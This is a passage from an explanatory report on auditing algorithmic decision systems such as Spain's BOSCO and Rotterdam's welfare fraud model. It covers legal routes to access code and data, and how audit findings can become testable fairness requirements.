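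| Decompile it so that another program can work with it | Allowed, for the parts needed | No |
| Decompile it to correct errors that stop it working as intended | Allowed | Not entirely, but it can set conditions |
| Decompile it to look for discrimination | No specific right | Yes |

The first row covers controlled input tests on a copy. In the last row, an outsider has no clear right, but a deployer might. Suppose a city buys a fraud score from a vendor and suspects that the score penalises people with poor Dutch. If a discriminatory rule counts as an error, the city could decompile the program to remove the rule and ask an auditor to help. *Top System* concerned a malfunction in an application used by a Belgian government office, so it is uncertain whether courts would treat a discriminatory rule as an error.

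### What trade secrecy protects

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights in a credit score can qualify. The owner has a claim against someone who steals the information or breaks a promise of confidence, but not against someone who works it out.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" it penalises. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession. Patent law is part of the reason. It gives inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing their inventions. If trade secrecy also blocked reverse engineering, a company could have a permanent monopoly without publishing anything.

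Contracts can restrict reverse engineering that trade secret law allows, so a tester who clicks "I agree" may give up the right to do it. The EU rule covers only people who have no valid duty to refrain from reverse engineering. A licence can create such a duty, but it can't remove the right to watch a program run. US courts have gone further and enforced licences that ban reverse engineering altogether, including in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

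The number of queries may matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), competitors had used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that although anyone could request a single quote, taking so many could still be improper because together they reproduced much of a secret database. An auditor who sends 41 queries and publishes a finding about discrimination is in a very different position from a rival who rebuilds the product. Copying a whole model and posting it online would bring the auditor closer to the rival's position. The auditor can reduce the legal risk by publishing the measured gaps and keeping the copy private.

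European journalists have some further protection. The Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions for freedom of expression and for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. It also leaves in place any law that requires a public authority to disclose information.

### Spain's ruling on source code

Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018 and won a final judgment in September 2025. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that Spain's transparency council had rejected the ministry's security objections but accepted its claim to intellectual property. Two courts ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024. In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court overturned both rulings and ordered the government to hand over the code.

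Civio argued that copyright could not cover BOSCO because Spanish law excludes legal rules and official acts from protection. The judges disagreed, classing BOSCO as a computer program that helps apply the rules. The state owns the copyright, but Spain's transparency law requires officials to weigh intellectual property against the value of disclosure, and a risk of unauthorised use is not enough on its own to justify a refusal.

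In BOSCO's case, the judges found that the state had only a weak interest in protecting the code. Copyright exists largely so that creators can recover what they invest, but the government built BOSCO because electricity law required it to check applicants, and it does not use the program to compete in a market. The judges added that the state could limit any harm by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, or by having it sign a confidentiality undertaking.

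The security argument was more specific. An official whose unit runs BOSCO reported that attackers could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about, and that the ministry would struggle to detect such an attack. Attackers might see applicants' incomes and disabilities, learn who had suffered gender-based violence, or get into other ministry databases. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre advised that releasing any program's source code makes its vulnerabilities more serious.

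The Supreme Court could not reopen these findings of fact, so it accepted that the risk existed. But it objected that all source code carries this risk, so nobody could ever obtain any if the risk alone justified a refusal. It also objected that the lower courts had not weighed the risk against the reasons for disclosure. The judges noted that the code contains no applicants' data, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite similar concerns.

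The judges also argued that openness can improve security, because officials take more care and outsiders find flaws early. This is plausible, but it is as general as the argument they had just rejected. Outsiders improve a program only if competent people read it and the ministry fixes what they find. The judges could have made a more careful comparison by considering which lines of BOSCO are dangerous to reveal. The ministry could remove passwords or the addresses of internal servers, which have nothing to do with who qualifies for a discount. Civio's fallback request, for only the part of the code that makes the decision, would have met much of the security concern, but the court granted access to the whole program.

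The government had also offered to explain how BOSCO works instead of releasing the code, but the judges held that this was not enough. BOSCO returns a green or red flag, the electricity company has to follow it, and a refused applicant normally gets no reasons. Any error affects everyone in the same situation. Spain had no independent body to check such programs, so only the code would let Civio verify exactly whether the instructions match the law.

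### How far the ruling reaches

In the BOSCO judgment, the Spanish judges wrote that transparency may sometimes require access to source code. They relied on several features of BOSCO: the state wrote it, it decides without human involvement, it gives no reasons, and it controls a benefit for people in need. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* presents the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights, which is too broad where source code is concerned. A fraud score that a vendor owns and an official reviews shares only some of BOSCO's features. Spanish courts could still order the release of its code, but they would have to weigh the vendor's commercial interest.

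The judgment is also binding only in Spain. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software, contrasts the judgment with a Dutch case that a volunteer lost after asking for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates. A French law of 2016 treats source code as a government document that officials must release in certain circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access.

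Civio won its case but was still waiting for BOSCO's code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year, which made enforcement a goal for 2026. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes a €25,000 grant to Civio for the next stage. In August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that cite the judgment, with algorithms in social security and public employment services among its priorities. It also planned to record which agencies were failing to comply and what excuses they gave. Vink does not say whether the ministry had handed over the code by then.

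Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Civio found that the central government had not obeyed 324 transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025, and that regional and local bodies had not obeyed 942. An auditor who relies on a right of access should therefore allow for years of waiting. The auditor should also ask for documents as well as code, because the public has so far learned more about BOSCO from the functional description and test cases that Civio got in 2019 than from the judgment.

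### When a vendor owns the code

US agencies often buy their benefits software, and the law strongly protects vendors against disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can qualify if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The government no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The test also doesn't require a judge to consider what the public would gain from the code, as a Spanish judge must.

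State records laws vary, but reporters meet the same trade secrets objection. Feathers writes that agencies regularly use it to turn him away. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people and had an error rate of 93%. Their lawyers learned what they know about its design largely through lawsuits. In 2021 more than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the system's source code, but the bill never got out of committee.

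A lawsuit over a decision can succeed even when a request for the code fails. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The court did not order the company to reveal its formula, reasoning that if a secret formula prevents a fair process, the remedy is for the public body to stop using it for such decisions. The district settled and agreed to stop. This answers the investment argument quite well, because it protects the teachers' right to a fair hearing without exposing the company's formula. However, an auditor still learns nothing about how the formula treated different groups.

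An agency has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract, when it can insist on a right to test the software and publish the results.

### Asking for an explanation

People affected by a decision can sometimes get information that outsiders cannot. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, it was unclear how much information that phrase covered.

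In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. She asked the credit agency why. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

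That last suggestion is a controlled input test that the deployer runs on the person's own record. If the agency tells an applicant that she would have passed with a different address, she learns something about the effect of address that an outside auditor might need dozens of queries to establish. An auditor could collect such explanations from several hundred people and look for a pattern. But the deployer chooses which change to report. A lender that penalises certain districts could truthfully tell everyone that a higher income would have been enough, so people should ask about particular inputs.

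The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from the right of access.

The right to an explanation covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which leaves a large gap. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Spain's data protection agency reached a similar conclusion about BOSCO in November 2024, as the Tribunal Supremo notes. The law is less clear when a model only suggests whom an official should investigate. The person affected would need evidence of whether the official considered each case properly or simply worked down the list.

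Employees may have a collective right as well. Spain requires companies to tell workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions. In July 2025 its National Court applied this duty to Foundever Spain, which used algorithms to organise shifts and breaks (Bonnet Parejo, 2025, *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*). A works council can ask about a system that covers the whole staff, so it does not have to work out how the system operates from individual files.

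### Pooling people's own data

The GDPR also gives people the right to make a data subject access request, whether or not a machine made the decision. The first copy of the data is free, and the organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three for complex requests. The Uber drivers relied on the British version of this right.

Companies have argued that people abuse their right of access when they use it to build a case or to pool their data. Uber made this argument against drivers, and an Amsterdam court rejected it in 2021. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose more about its automated decisions and did not accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to refuse. Later that year the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted his dental records in order to sue his dentist did not have to give a reason for his request.

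In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the right as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The proposal would let an organisation refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission's concern is real, since some people send requests mainly to extract a settlement. But on a literal reading, a driver who wants to know what share of a fare Uber kept also has a purpose other than data protection. A company facing a few hundred coordinated requests would have an excuse to refuse them all, and each driver would then have to complain or sue. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.

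It would not apply in Britain, which changed its own law in 2025. People there are entitled to what an organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. This limit could affect a study like the one of Uber, which needed dozens of files on each driver.

### Researcher access to large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers their own right to access data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 provides two routes. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit groups, can collect data that is already public on a platform. To get internal data, a researcher has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that the data will be secure. The researcher applies to a national regulator, which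 decides whether to send the platform a formal request. This second route opened on 29 October 2025.

The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A study of whether job ads reach women would qualify. In principle, so would a study of how much a paid checkmark increases reach on X, which Bekavac and Mayer could not determine from X's code. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must also propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

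In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. In one of them, X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting it themselves. EU law limits what a platform can forbid these researchers to do by contract, while US law has no general limit of this kind.

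Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the strongest right of research access in Europe, covers Facebook's ads and X's timeline. It does not give researchers access to systems that decide on benefits, such as Rotterdam's fraud model, or to a credit agency's score.

### When privacy law closes the data

Privacy law lets a driver obtain her own trip records but stops Uber from giving an auditor everyone else's. Both rules follow from the principle that people should control what others learn about them. Privacy law particularly hinders fairness audits because they need sensitive data. The GDPR restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health and religion, so a deployer may never have recorded the trait on which its system discriminates. A deployer that has recorded the trait needs a specific legal ground to share it.

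Even with names removed, a record with a person's age, district, number of children and length of last relationship may fit only one resident of a city. Rotterdam therefore had good reason to hesitate before sharing its training data, even though the reporters could not have done most of their work without it.

One compromise is for the auditor to send the tests to the data. It works roughly like this:

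1. The deployer gives the auditor a list of the columns and some invented records in the same format.
2. The auditor writes the analysis and checks that it runs on the invented records.
3. The deployer runs it on the real ones.
4. The deployer returns only totals, such as the number of men and women flagged, and leaves out very small groups.

Amsterdam agreed to such an arrangement when Lighthouse Reports examined its Smart Check model. Simulations by Zaccour and colleagues suggest that such totals are usually enough to measure a gap between groups.

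Totals can still reveal personal information. If 12 people in a district were flagged and 11 of them were under 60, anyone who knows the district's only welfare recipient aged 60 or over knows that person was flagged. The deployer therefore has to check each new table against all the earlier ones, which limits how many questions the auditor can ask. An auditor who sees only totals also can't notice oddities in the records, such as the language code 0 that nobody in Rotterdam could explain.

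The larger difficulty is that the auditor must trust the deployer not to run the analysis on a cleaned-up file. The auditor can partly guard against this by asking for totals that should match published figures. If 50 volunteers obtain their own records and scores through access requests, the auditor can also ask the deployer to run the same analysis on those 50, then compare the result with an independent calculation. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, though a match would not prove that the other records were genuine.

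### Whether people would game a published rule

Agencies that look for fraud can argue more convincingly than BOSCO's ministry could that people who are cheating can avoid an investigation if they know what triggers it. For example, a tax office that announced it never checks claims under €500 would receive many claims just below that amount.

The risk of gaming is a more serious objection for some systems than for others. BOSCO applies conditions already published in a decree, and anyone who reads and meets them is entitled to the discount. People also can't easily change their age or the number of children they have. The objection is strongest for inputs that people can easily alter without changing whether they owe money. Under the old French benefits model, for example, a household could lower its risk score by emailing the agency. But such an input is also poor evidence of error, so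 the fear of gaming is partly a reason to drop the input.

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to pick out addresses for fraud checks. The state kept its risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. But in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life. Nobody could check whether the system discriminated without knowing the indicators or how the model worked, and the law had no other safeguard to compensate. The judges did not order the state to publish the model, so an agency might still keep a model confidential if it let an independent body examine it.

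The BOSCO judgment leaves the same possibility open. A lower court had relied on an exception that protects official inspections, and the Tribunal Supremo rejected this because the lower court had given no reasons for applying it. An agency that brought evidence of likely evasion would have a better case. Even then, the safeguards the judges proposed for copyright would suit a fraud model. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can test the current version of the model and publish the gaps between groups without telling anyone how to avoid a check.

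France may soon provide better evidence, because the full code of its family benefits model has been online since January 2026. If claimants are gaming the model, checks on households it selects should find fewer overpayments over time, while checks on randomly chosen households should find about as many as before. The benefits agency already collects both sets of results and could publish the comparison.

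## Turning findings into fairness requirements

Measuring how a system treats people does not settle how its deployer should redesign it. In Rotterdam, reporters with a copy of the city's welfare fraud model found that having poor rather than good Dutch made a person about 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. This finding is consistent with deleting the language inputs, limiting their effect, investigating fewer people or giving up scoring altogether, but some of these responses might not help the people who had been investigated needlessly.

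### Requirement, specification and assumption

The software engineer Michael Jackson developed a theory that separates what people want from a machine from what the machine does. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, apply it to fairness. A *requirement* is a condition that should hold in the world once the machine is in use. A *specification* describes what the machine does where it meets the world, in terms of the data it receives and the outputs it returns. *Domain assumptions* are the facts about the world that people rely on when they expect the machine to have the desired effect. Programmers then write a program that carries out the specification. The case for any system has the same form:

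specification + assumptions ⇒ requirement

For BOSCO, the Spanish program that checks applications for an electricity discount, the requirement might be that every entitled person gets the discount. The specification might be that the program returns "grant" whenever an applicant's data satisfy any of the legal routes. A program that met this specification would meet the requirement only if all entitled people applied and the electricity companies sent correct data. Even if every refusal up to the end of 2018 had been a mistake, correcting the code would still have left roughly 2.5 million of the estimated 4.5 million entitled people without the discount.

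Jackson's terms also help an auditor sort faults by who can repair them.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement | A city asks its fraud team to find as many violations as possible and sets no limit on wrongful investigations | Politicians or managers change the goal |
| Wrong specification | BOSCO's design discards a widow's application because of her income, although her status could entitle her to the discount | Designers rewrite the rule |
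| False assumption | Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated, as if they resembled everyone on welfare | Developers collect better data or stop relying on the assumption |
| Coding error | The design gives the right income limit, but the code uses last year's | Programmers correct the code |

False assumptions are easy to miss because the software can be working as designed. Kulynych and colleagues imagine a program that distributes police officers fairly between neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, a fair distribution of officers can still harm them more, and an auditor who looked only at where the program sent officers would miss this.

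### From a finding to a requirement

There is no standard method for converting an audit finding into a requirement, but Jackson's distinctions suggest a procedure:

1. State the finding and its uncertainty, including which version of the system and which people it covers.
2. Name the expectation that the finding violates, and say who holds it. It may come from a law, a city's own policy or the people affected.
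3. Locate the design choice responsible, such as an input, the training data or the threshold. The choice may also lie outside the software, for example in how staff work through a list.
4. Ask the people affected, caseworkers and lawyers what should hold instead.
5. Write a requirement that names the groups, the measure and the largest acceptable gap.
6. Attach a test, the data the test needs, and an owner who has to run it and act on the result.

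Without the consultation, nobody can tell whether a repair is enough, because no one has said what should be true of people's lives afterwards. Auditors may be tempted to skip it because they can often see an obvious repair, but that repair is usually a change to the specification.

### The Rotterdam language finding

The finding applies to the model version that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021, and to the people in its training data, who did not resemble the city's welfare population. The direction of the effect is well established because it also appeared in synthetic data, but the figure of 2.22 could differ for the whole population. The finding does not show whether people with poor Dutch had more violations.

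The model violated an expectation that several Dutch bodies held. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) cites the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin, and therefore by race. Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had too few safeguards. The city executive accepted all of the audit office's six recommendations. Among people on welfare, language is a plausible but imperfect proxy for origin. Nationally, 51% of people who receive municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background and 9% have a Western migration background. Rotterdam refused to give the reporters its own figures.

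The design choice is hard to isolate because deleting the roughly 20 inputs that measured language directly would have left some of the same information in the model. Braun and colleagues found that caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were unlikely to find a job quickly, and the model received those estimates. Other inputs, mostly about meetings and contact with the city, also recorded whether someone had completed the requirement.

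In April 2021, a trade union federation and a civil rights group urged the city council to stop profiling claimants until it was clear whether and how profiling could be lawful (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). They wanted the city to help claimants with their paperwork instead.

Two years later the foundation Algorithm Audit convened an independent commission on the Rotterdam model. Its non-binding advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), judges the model's inputs one by one and is the closest real example of the procedure. The commission's five members were a researcher at Rotterdam's ombudsman, Amsterdam's ombudsman, a Tilburg alderman and two academics. The foundation also consulted people who had been subject to the algorithm, their advocates, lawyers, journalists and the city. According to Leiden University's *Algoprudence*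 (2023), the advice went to the Dutch minister for digitalisation in November 2023.

The commission accepted profiling under strict conditions. It ruled out using low literacy, postcode, sex, number of children and caseworkers' opinions of a person's assertiveness. It allowed age, missed appointments, reminders to send in information, and whether someone lives with a housemate or partner. It considered models as complex as Rotterdam's too hard to explain and recommended combining profiling with random selection.

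Some of the permitted inputs could act as proxies for language skills. A person who can't read the city's letters is more likely to miss an appointment or need a reminder, and the commission noted that jargon and complicated web forms can be obstacles. The reporters' high-scoring profile of an Arabic-speaking migrant also included sharing a home. In Jackson's terms, the commission's list is a specification, because it defines what the machine may receive. It protects people with poor Dutch only if the permitted inputs reveal little about how well someone knows the language.

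### Three candidate requirements

Rotterdam could have written at least three rules in response to the language finding. The numerical limits here are only illustrations.

| Candidate | Wording | Test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ban | The model receives no measure of language or Dutch proficiency | Read the list of inputs | The code or its documentation |
| Language-change cap | Changing only a person's Dutch from good to poor makes a flag at most 1.1 times as likely | Score everyone twice | A copy of the model and realistic records |
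| Wrongful-flag cap | Among people with no violation, the share flagged differs by at most 5 percentage points between those who have passed the Dutch requirement and those who have not | Compare the flags with the results of random checks | Flags, language status and investigation results |

The input ban is the easiest requirement to check, but a model can comply with it and still exceed the wrongful-flag cap. Suppose a new model receives no language data and flags everyone who has missed two appointments. The city has 1,000 recipients with good Dutch and 1,000 with poor Dutch, and 800 people in each group have no violation. Among those without a violation, 40 people with good Dutch have missed two appointments, compared with 120 people with poor Dutch, who found the letters harder to read. The false positive rates are therefore 5% and 15%, a gap twice as large as the cap allows.

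This model also meets the language-change cap, because it has no language field and so the test can't change anyone's score. A tester could change missed appointments along with language, but would first have to decide which differences between the groups count as effects of language. That decision needs an argument about what is a fair reason to investigate someone, which a scoring experiment can't provide.

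Trained models make the problem worse because nobody chooses the proxy. *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (Rathenau Instituut, 2022) gives the example of a system that is not given people's sex but finds a previously unknown link between sex and credit card data. A proxy can also come from another system. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that may lawfully use nationality to check for money laundering. If the bank's credit model uses the resulting risk score, nationality can influence who gets credit even though it is not an input to that model.

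The wrongful-flag cap also has a gap. A model could add points for poor Dutch and subtract points for another trait common among the same people, so that the group as a whole meets the cap. People with poor Dutch who lack the other trait would still be penalized. The best choice is therefore to make the wrongful-flag cap the requirement and keep the language-change cap as part of the specification. An input ban may help the model meet both caps, and the city may have legal reasons for a ban anyway.

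### What the wrongful-flag cap would take

The reporters could not have tested whether the model met the cap on wrongful flags, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations. The city had those results but would still have needed many random checks, because investigations of people the model flagged provide no information about the people it did not flag.

The number needed follows from the usual formula for comparing two groups. Suppose the model flags about 10% of people with no violation, and the city wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points:

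2 × 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 770 people with no violation per group

About 21% of the people Rotterdam picked at random had a violation, so it would have to check roughly 970 people in each group, or 1,940 in all. That is more than the 1,000 to 1,500 people it used to investigate in a year. It could combine two years of results, or accept a margin of 5 points and check about 700 people. Each random check also intrudes on someone the city has no particular reason to suspect. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a fairness measure that requires more data, as this one does, can create new privacy harms.

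The city already records language status, but a similar cap for ethnicity would require data that the deployer may not have. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem at the Dutch Executive Agency for Education and used a bias detection tool that works without data on protected groups. Such a tool can help an auditor find people whom a system treats differently, but checking a cap on the gap between two named groups requires knowing or estimating who belongs to each.

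The definition of a wrongful flag matters as much as the arithmetic. Rotterdam's "fraud" label included honest mistakes. If a woman with poor Dutch misunderstands a form and is then flagged and visited at home, the city will record the flag as correct. The city could therefore meet a cap based on those records, and appear to treat groups equally, while investigators kept visiting people whose only mistake was misunderstanding a form. It would have to decide whether the requirement also protects people who make honest mistakes or only those whose files contain no errors.

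A complete version of the requirement might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Among people who have not deliberately broken the rules, the share selected for investigation differs by at most 5 percentage points between those who have passed the Dutch requirement and those who have not |
| Scope | The whole selection process, including staff who choose from the model's list |
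| Test | Every two years, compare selections with the results of random checks, and publish the gap with its margin of error |
| Data | Language status, selections, and results that separate mistakes from deliberate fraud |
| Assumption | Investigators judge both groups equally accurately |
| Owner | A named official outside the fraud team, who must suspend the model if the measured gap exceeds the cap |

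The assumption needs its own check. Investigators may be quicker to see deliberate fraud in someone who can't explain a mistake in Dutch, and this would make wrongful flags look correct. The city could have a second investigator review a sample of files with the person's language status removed.

A requirement's owner matters because checks can go unused, as when nobody ran Rotterdam's existing script for finding over-represented groups. The script did not cover language, so running it would not have tested the language gap directly. After the audit office's report, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) set out who was responsible for high-risk algorithms at the political, policy and control levels. It planned to hire an algorithm expert, widen the privacy officer's role and set up an advisory board. These changes would give a future requirement an owner, although an advisory board would be a weak one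 if it could not stop a model.

### A standard that is too easy to meet

Even a requirement with a test and an owner can achieve little if its wording is loose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in forensic software. Crime laboratories use *probabilistic genotyping software* to estimate how strongly a DNA sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. Laboratories must test the software before using it in real cases, and an American standard from 2020, ASB 018, specifies how.

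Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five audit reports from four laboratories, all on the program STRmix. They treated each "shall" in the standard as a requirement and read it as leniently as possible. Under that reading, all five audits could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

One of its aims was to test the software together with the analyst who uses it. The analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Two other laboratories avoided the issue by giving the software the true number, which an analyst would not know in a real case. The standard permits this because it only requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of wrong estimates. A separate clause requires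 them to "address" accuracy, so they never have to measure how the analyst's errors affect it.

The standard also omits steps needed to achieve its aims. It defines validation as checking the software against "predetermined specifications", but doesn't require laboratories to write any. Maryland's audit reported that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and described this performance as expected, but hadn't specified an unacceptable rate beforehand. The standard was meant to make laboratories identify the kinds of sample for which they should not use the software, but none of the five audits identified any. The omission matters because US courts have excluded results for samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, and one court counted compliance with standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

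The sample of five audits is small, since around 100 such reports probably exist, and three of the five were finished before the standard came out. Jin and colleagues also deliberately chose the most lenient reading, so their study shows what the wording allows, not how a strict assessor would apply it. But the early audits support their argument in one respect, because if laboratories could meet the standard with work they had already done, it required little that was new.

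A city could make the same mistake with language if it wrote that officials "shall consider the effect of Dutch proficiency and address any disparity", because they could comply by holding a meeting. Jin and colleagues recommend naming who must act, the least they must do, the steps that have to come first and a criterion that a result can clearly fail. They also suggest that drafters ask what is the least somebody could do and still comply. For the wrongful-flag cap, somebody might test only the model and ignore the staff who choose from its list, so the scope has to include those staff.

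### What the research offers

Few researchers have worked on this stage. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, reviewed 135 studies and found 16 with useful material on requirements and six on maintaining a system after release. By comparison, 55 dealt with preparing data.

Ramadan and colleagues argue that a fairness requirement should specify the people it protects, the traits that should not affect how they are treated, the data whose use is justified even if it affects groups unequally, and the measure of fairness. They criticise an invented rule that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". It is unclear whether the rule concerns approvals or errors, and a lender can hardly ignore an applicant's finances. By their criteria, the Rotterdam cap still lacks a list of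 justified inputs. For example, an unreported change in income might be a good reason to check someone's benefits even if such changes are more common in one group.

Ramadan and colleagues wrote that no existing research supported systematically specifying and verifying fairness requirements. They proposed a database of concepts, laws and data types that would help engineers fill in a template and then check a design against it. They had not yet built or tested the tool.

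Requirements can also conflict and go out of date. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (Farahani et al., 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary online supermarket that starts with the rule that all shoppers have equal access to goods. When a pandemic causes long queues, the supermarket reserves weekday hours for elderly shoppers, which conflicts with equal access. It then limits everyone to 20 items because stocks are low, but the government insists on unlimited sales of health products. The paper proposes software that keeps a model of its fairness requirements and adapts as they change, but demonstrates it only on this example.

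Automatic adaptation would suit benefits decisions poorly, because an auditor could not tell which rule had applied to a claimant on a given date. But requirements can still become outdated. If the government changed the Dutch language test, "has passed" would describe a different group of people, and the Rotterdam cap would need a new baseline. Giving each requirement a version number and a review date would solve most of this problem.

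Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, report the most extensive test of a method with real organisations. They adapted hazard analysis, which safety engineers use to find conditions that could lead to an accident. Analysts draw a diagram of the whole process, mark where unfair treatment could arise, rate each hazard by its impact and likelihood, and propose a control for each one. The researchers applied the method to recruitment and found 15 hazards at a machinery manufacturer and 14 at a public university. Many did not involve software, such as reviewers tiring after reading many applications or senior members dominating a selection committee.

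Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes. Their lists had only 7 of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and 6 of the university's 14 in common, so one analyst working alone would have missed several. University staff then pointed out another kind of problem, informal personnel arrangements that the diagram didn't show. An outside auditor who reconstructs a process from documents is likely to miss such arrangements too.

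The staff's reactions support keeping requirements separate from specifications. The manufacturer's representative agreed that the layout of a CV could unfairly influence reviewers and accepted the goal of preventing this, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. At the university, staff realised that several routine practices, such as having more than one reviewer and taking breaks between interviews, already protected candidates. Broccia and colleagues conclude that existing procedures may contain implicit fairness requirements. A developer who automates the reviewing during a redesign could therefore remove a protection that nobody had written down.

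The evidence is still limited. The study involved three human resources staff across the two organisations and no job candidates. Neither organisation introduced the proposed controls during the study, so it can't show that the controls make hiring fairer. The researchers who developed the method also carried out the analysis.

None of these works covers the full sequence of reconstructing a system from outside, writing a requirement and testing a replacement. The Rotterdam commission came closest, because it started from a model that journalists had made public and ended with advice on specific inputs. But it set no numerical limits and had no new model to test. Broccia and colleagues worked with the organisations' cooperation, and Jin and colleagues studied a standard that already existed. Each step of the procedure has some support, but there is little evidence that the steps work together.

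### Whether existing behaviour can show what is fair

Knowing what a model does cannot establish what it ought to do, which is why auditors need to name an expectation and consult people before writing requirements. Reconstructing the model can still help by turning a general argument about whether fraud models are fair into specific questions, such as whether missing an appointment is a good enough reason to investigate someone. It can also show that a proposed rule would not work. In Rotterdam, for example, a simple ban on using language would fail because other inputs contain hidden information about it.

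A more practical danger of relying on an audit is that its measure of fairness may have been chosen to fit the available data. Braun and colleagues explain that they compared selection rates because their data didn't allow a more ambitious measure. If the city had copied that measure into its requirements, its definition of fairness would have depended on what data the reporters could get. People affected by a system may care about something else, as the Uber drivers did when they asked researchers to measure waiting time. A requirement should therefore start from the harm people describe, and the deployer should collect new data if that harm can't be measured from existing records.

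### Whether the old purpose survives

A team can also repair every fault in a system that should not exist. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of facial recognition that works equally well on every skin colour and still puts the whole population under surveillance. They point out that Jackson's theory assumes people build machines to improve things, so it offers little help when the machine is the problem. Van Schie and colleagues, who traced the history behind Rotterdam's inputs, argue that older welfare norms about race and gender had become embedded in them. A team that deletes the worst inputs from the old list is still working with categories chosen to find suspects.

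This is a serious objection to the way most redesigns begin. When an auditor's report describes a fraud model, the natural next project is a fairer fraud model. The remedy is to ask during the consultation what the model is for, and to allow "no scoring" as an answer. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten asked for something close to this in 2021. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that providers will always cooperate, and propose tools that people can use from outside to protect themselves, such as ways for loan applicants to counter a harmful credit score.

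The Rotterdam commission's advice centres on the purpose of an investigation. If a city contacts people mainly to help them correct mistakes, El Aazani and colleagues would allow it to use more personal characteristics than if it treats them as suspects. For example, poor Dutch would then be a sensible reason to offer someone an appointment with an interpreter. They insist that the city would have to change how it works, not just send a friendlier letter. They suggest training staff to help, treating errors leniently and perhaps paying people a small amount for cooperating. They wrote their list of acceptable inputs for a city that mainly checks up on people, so a city that changed its purpose would have to reconsider the list.

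## What happened when systems were redesigned

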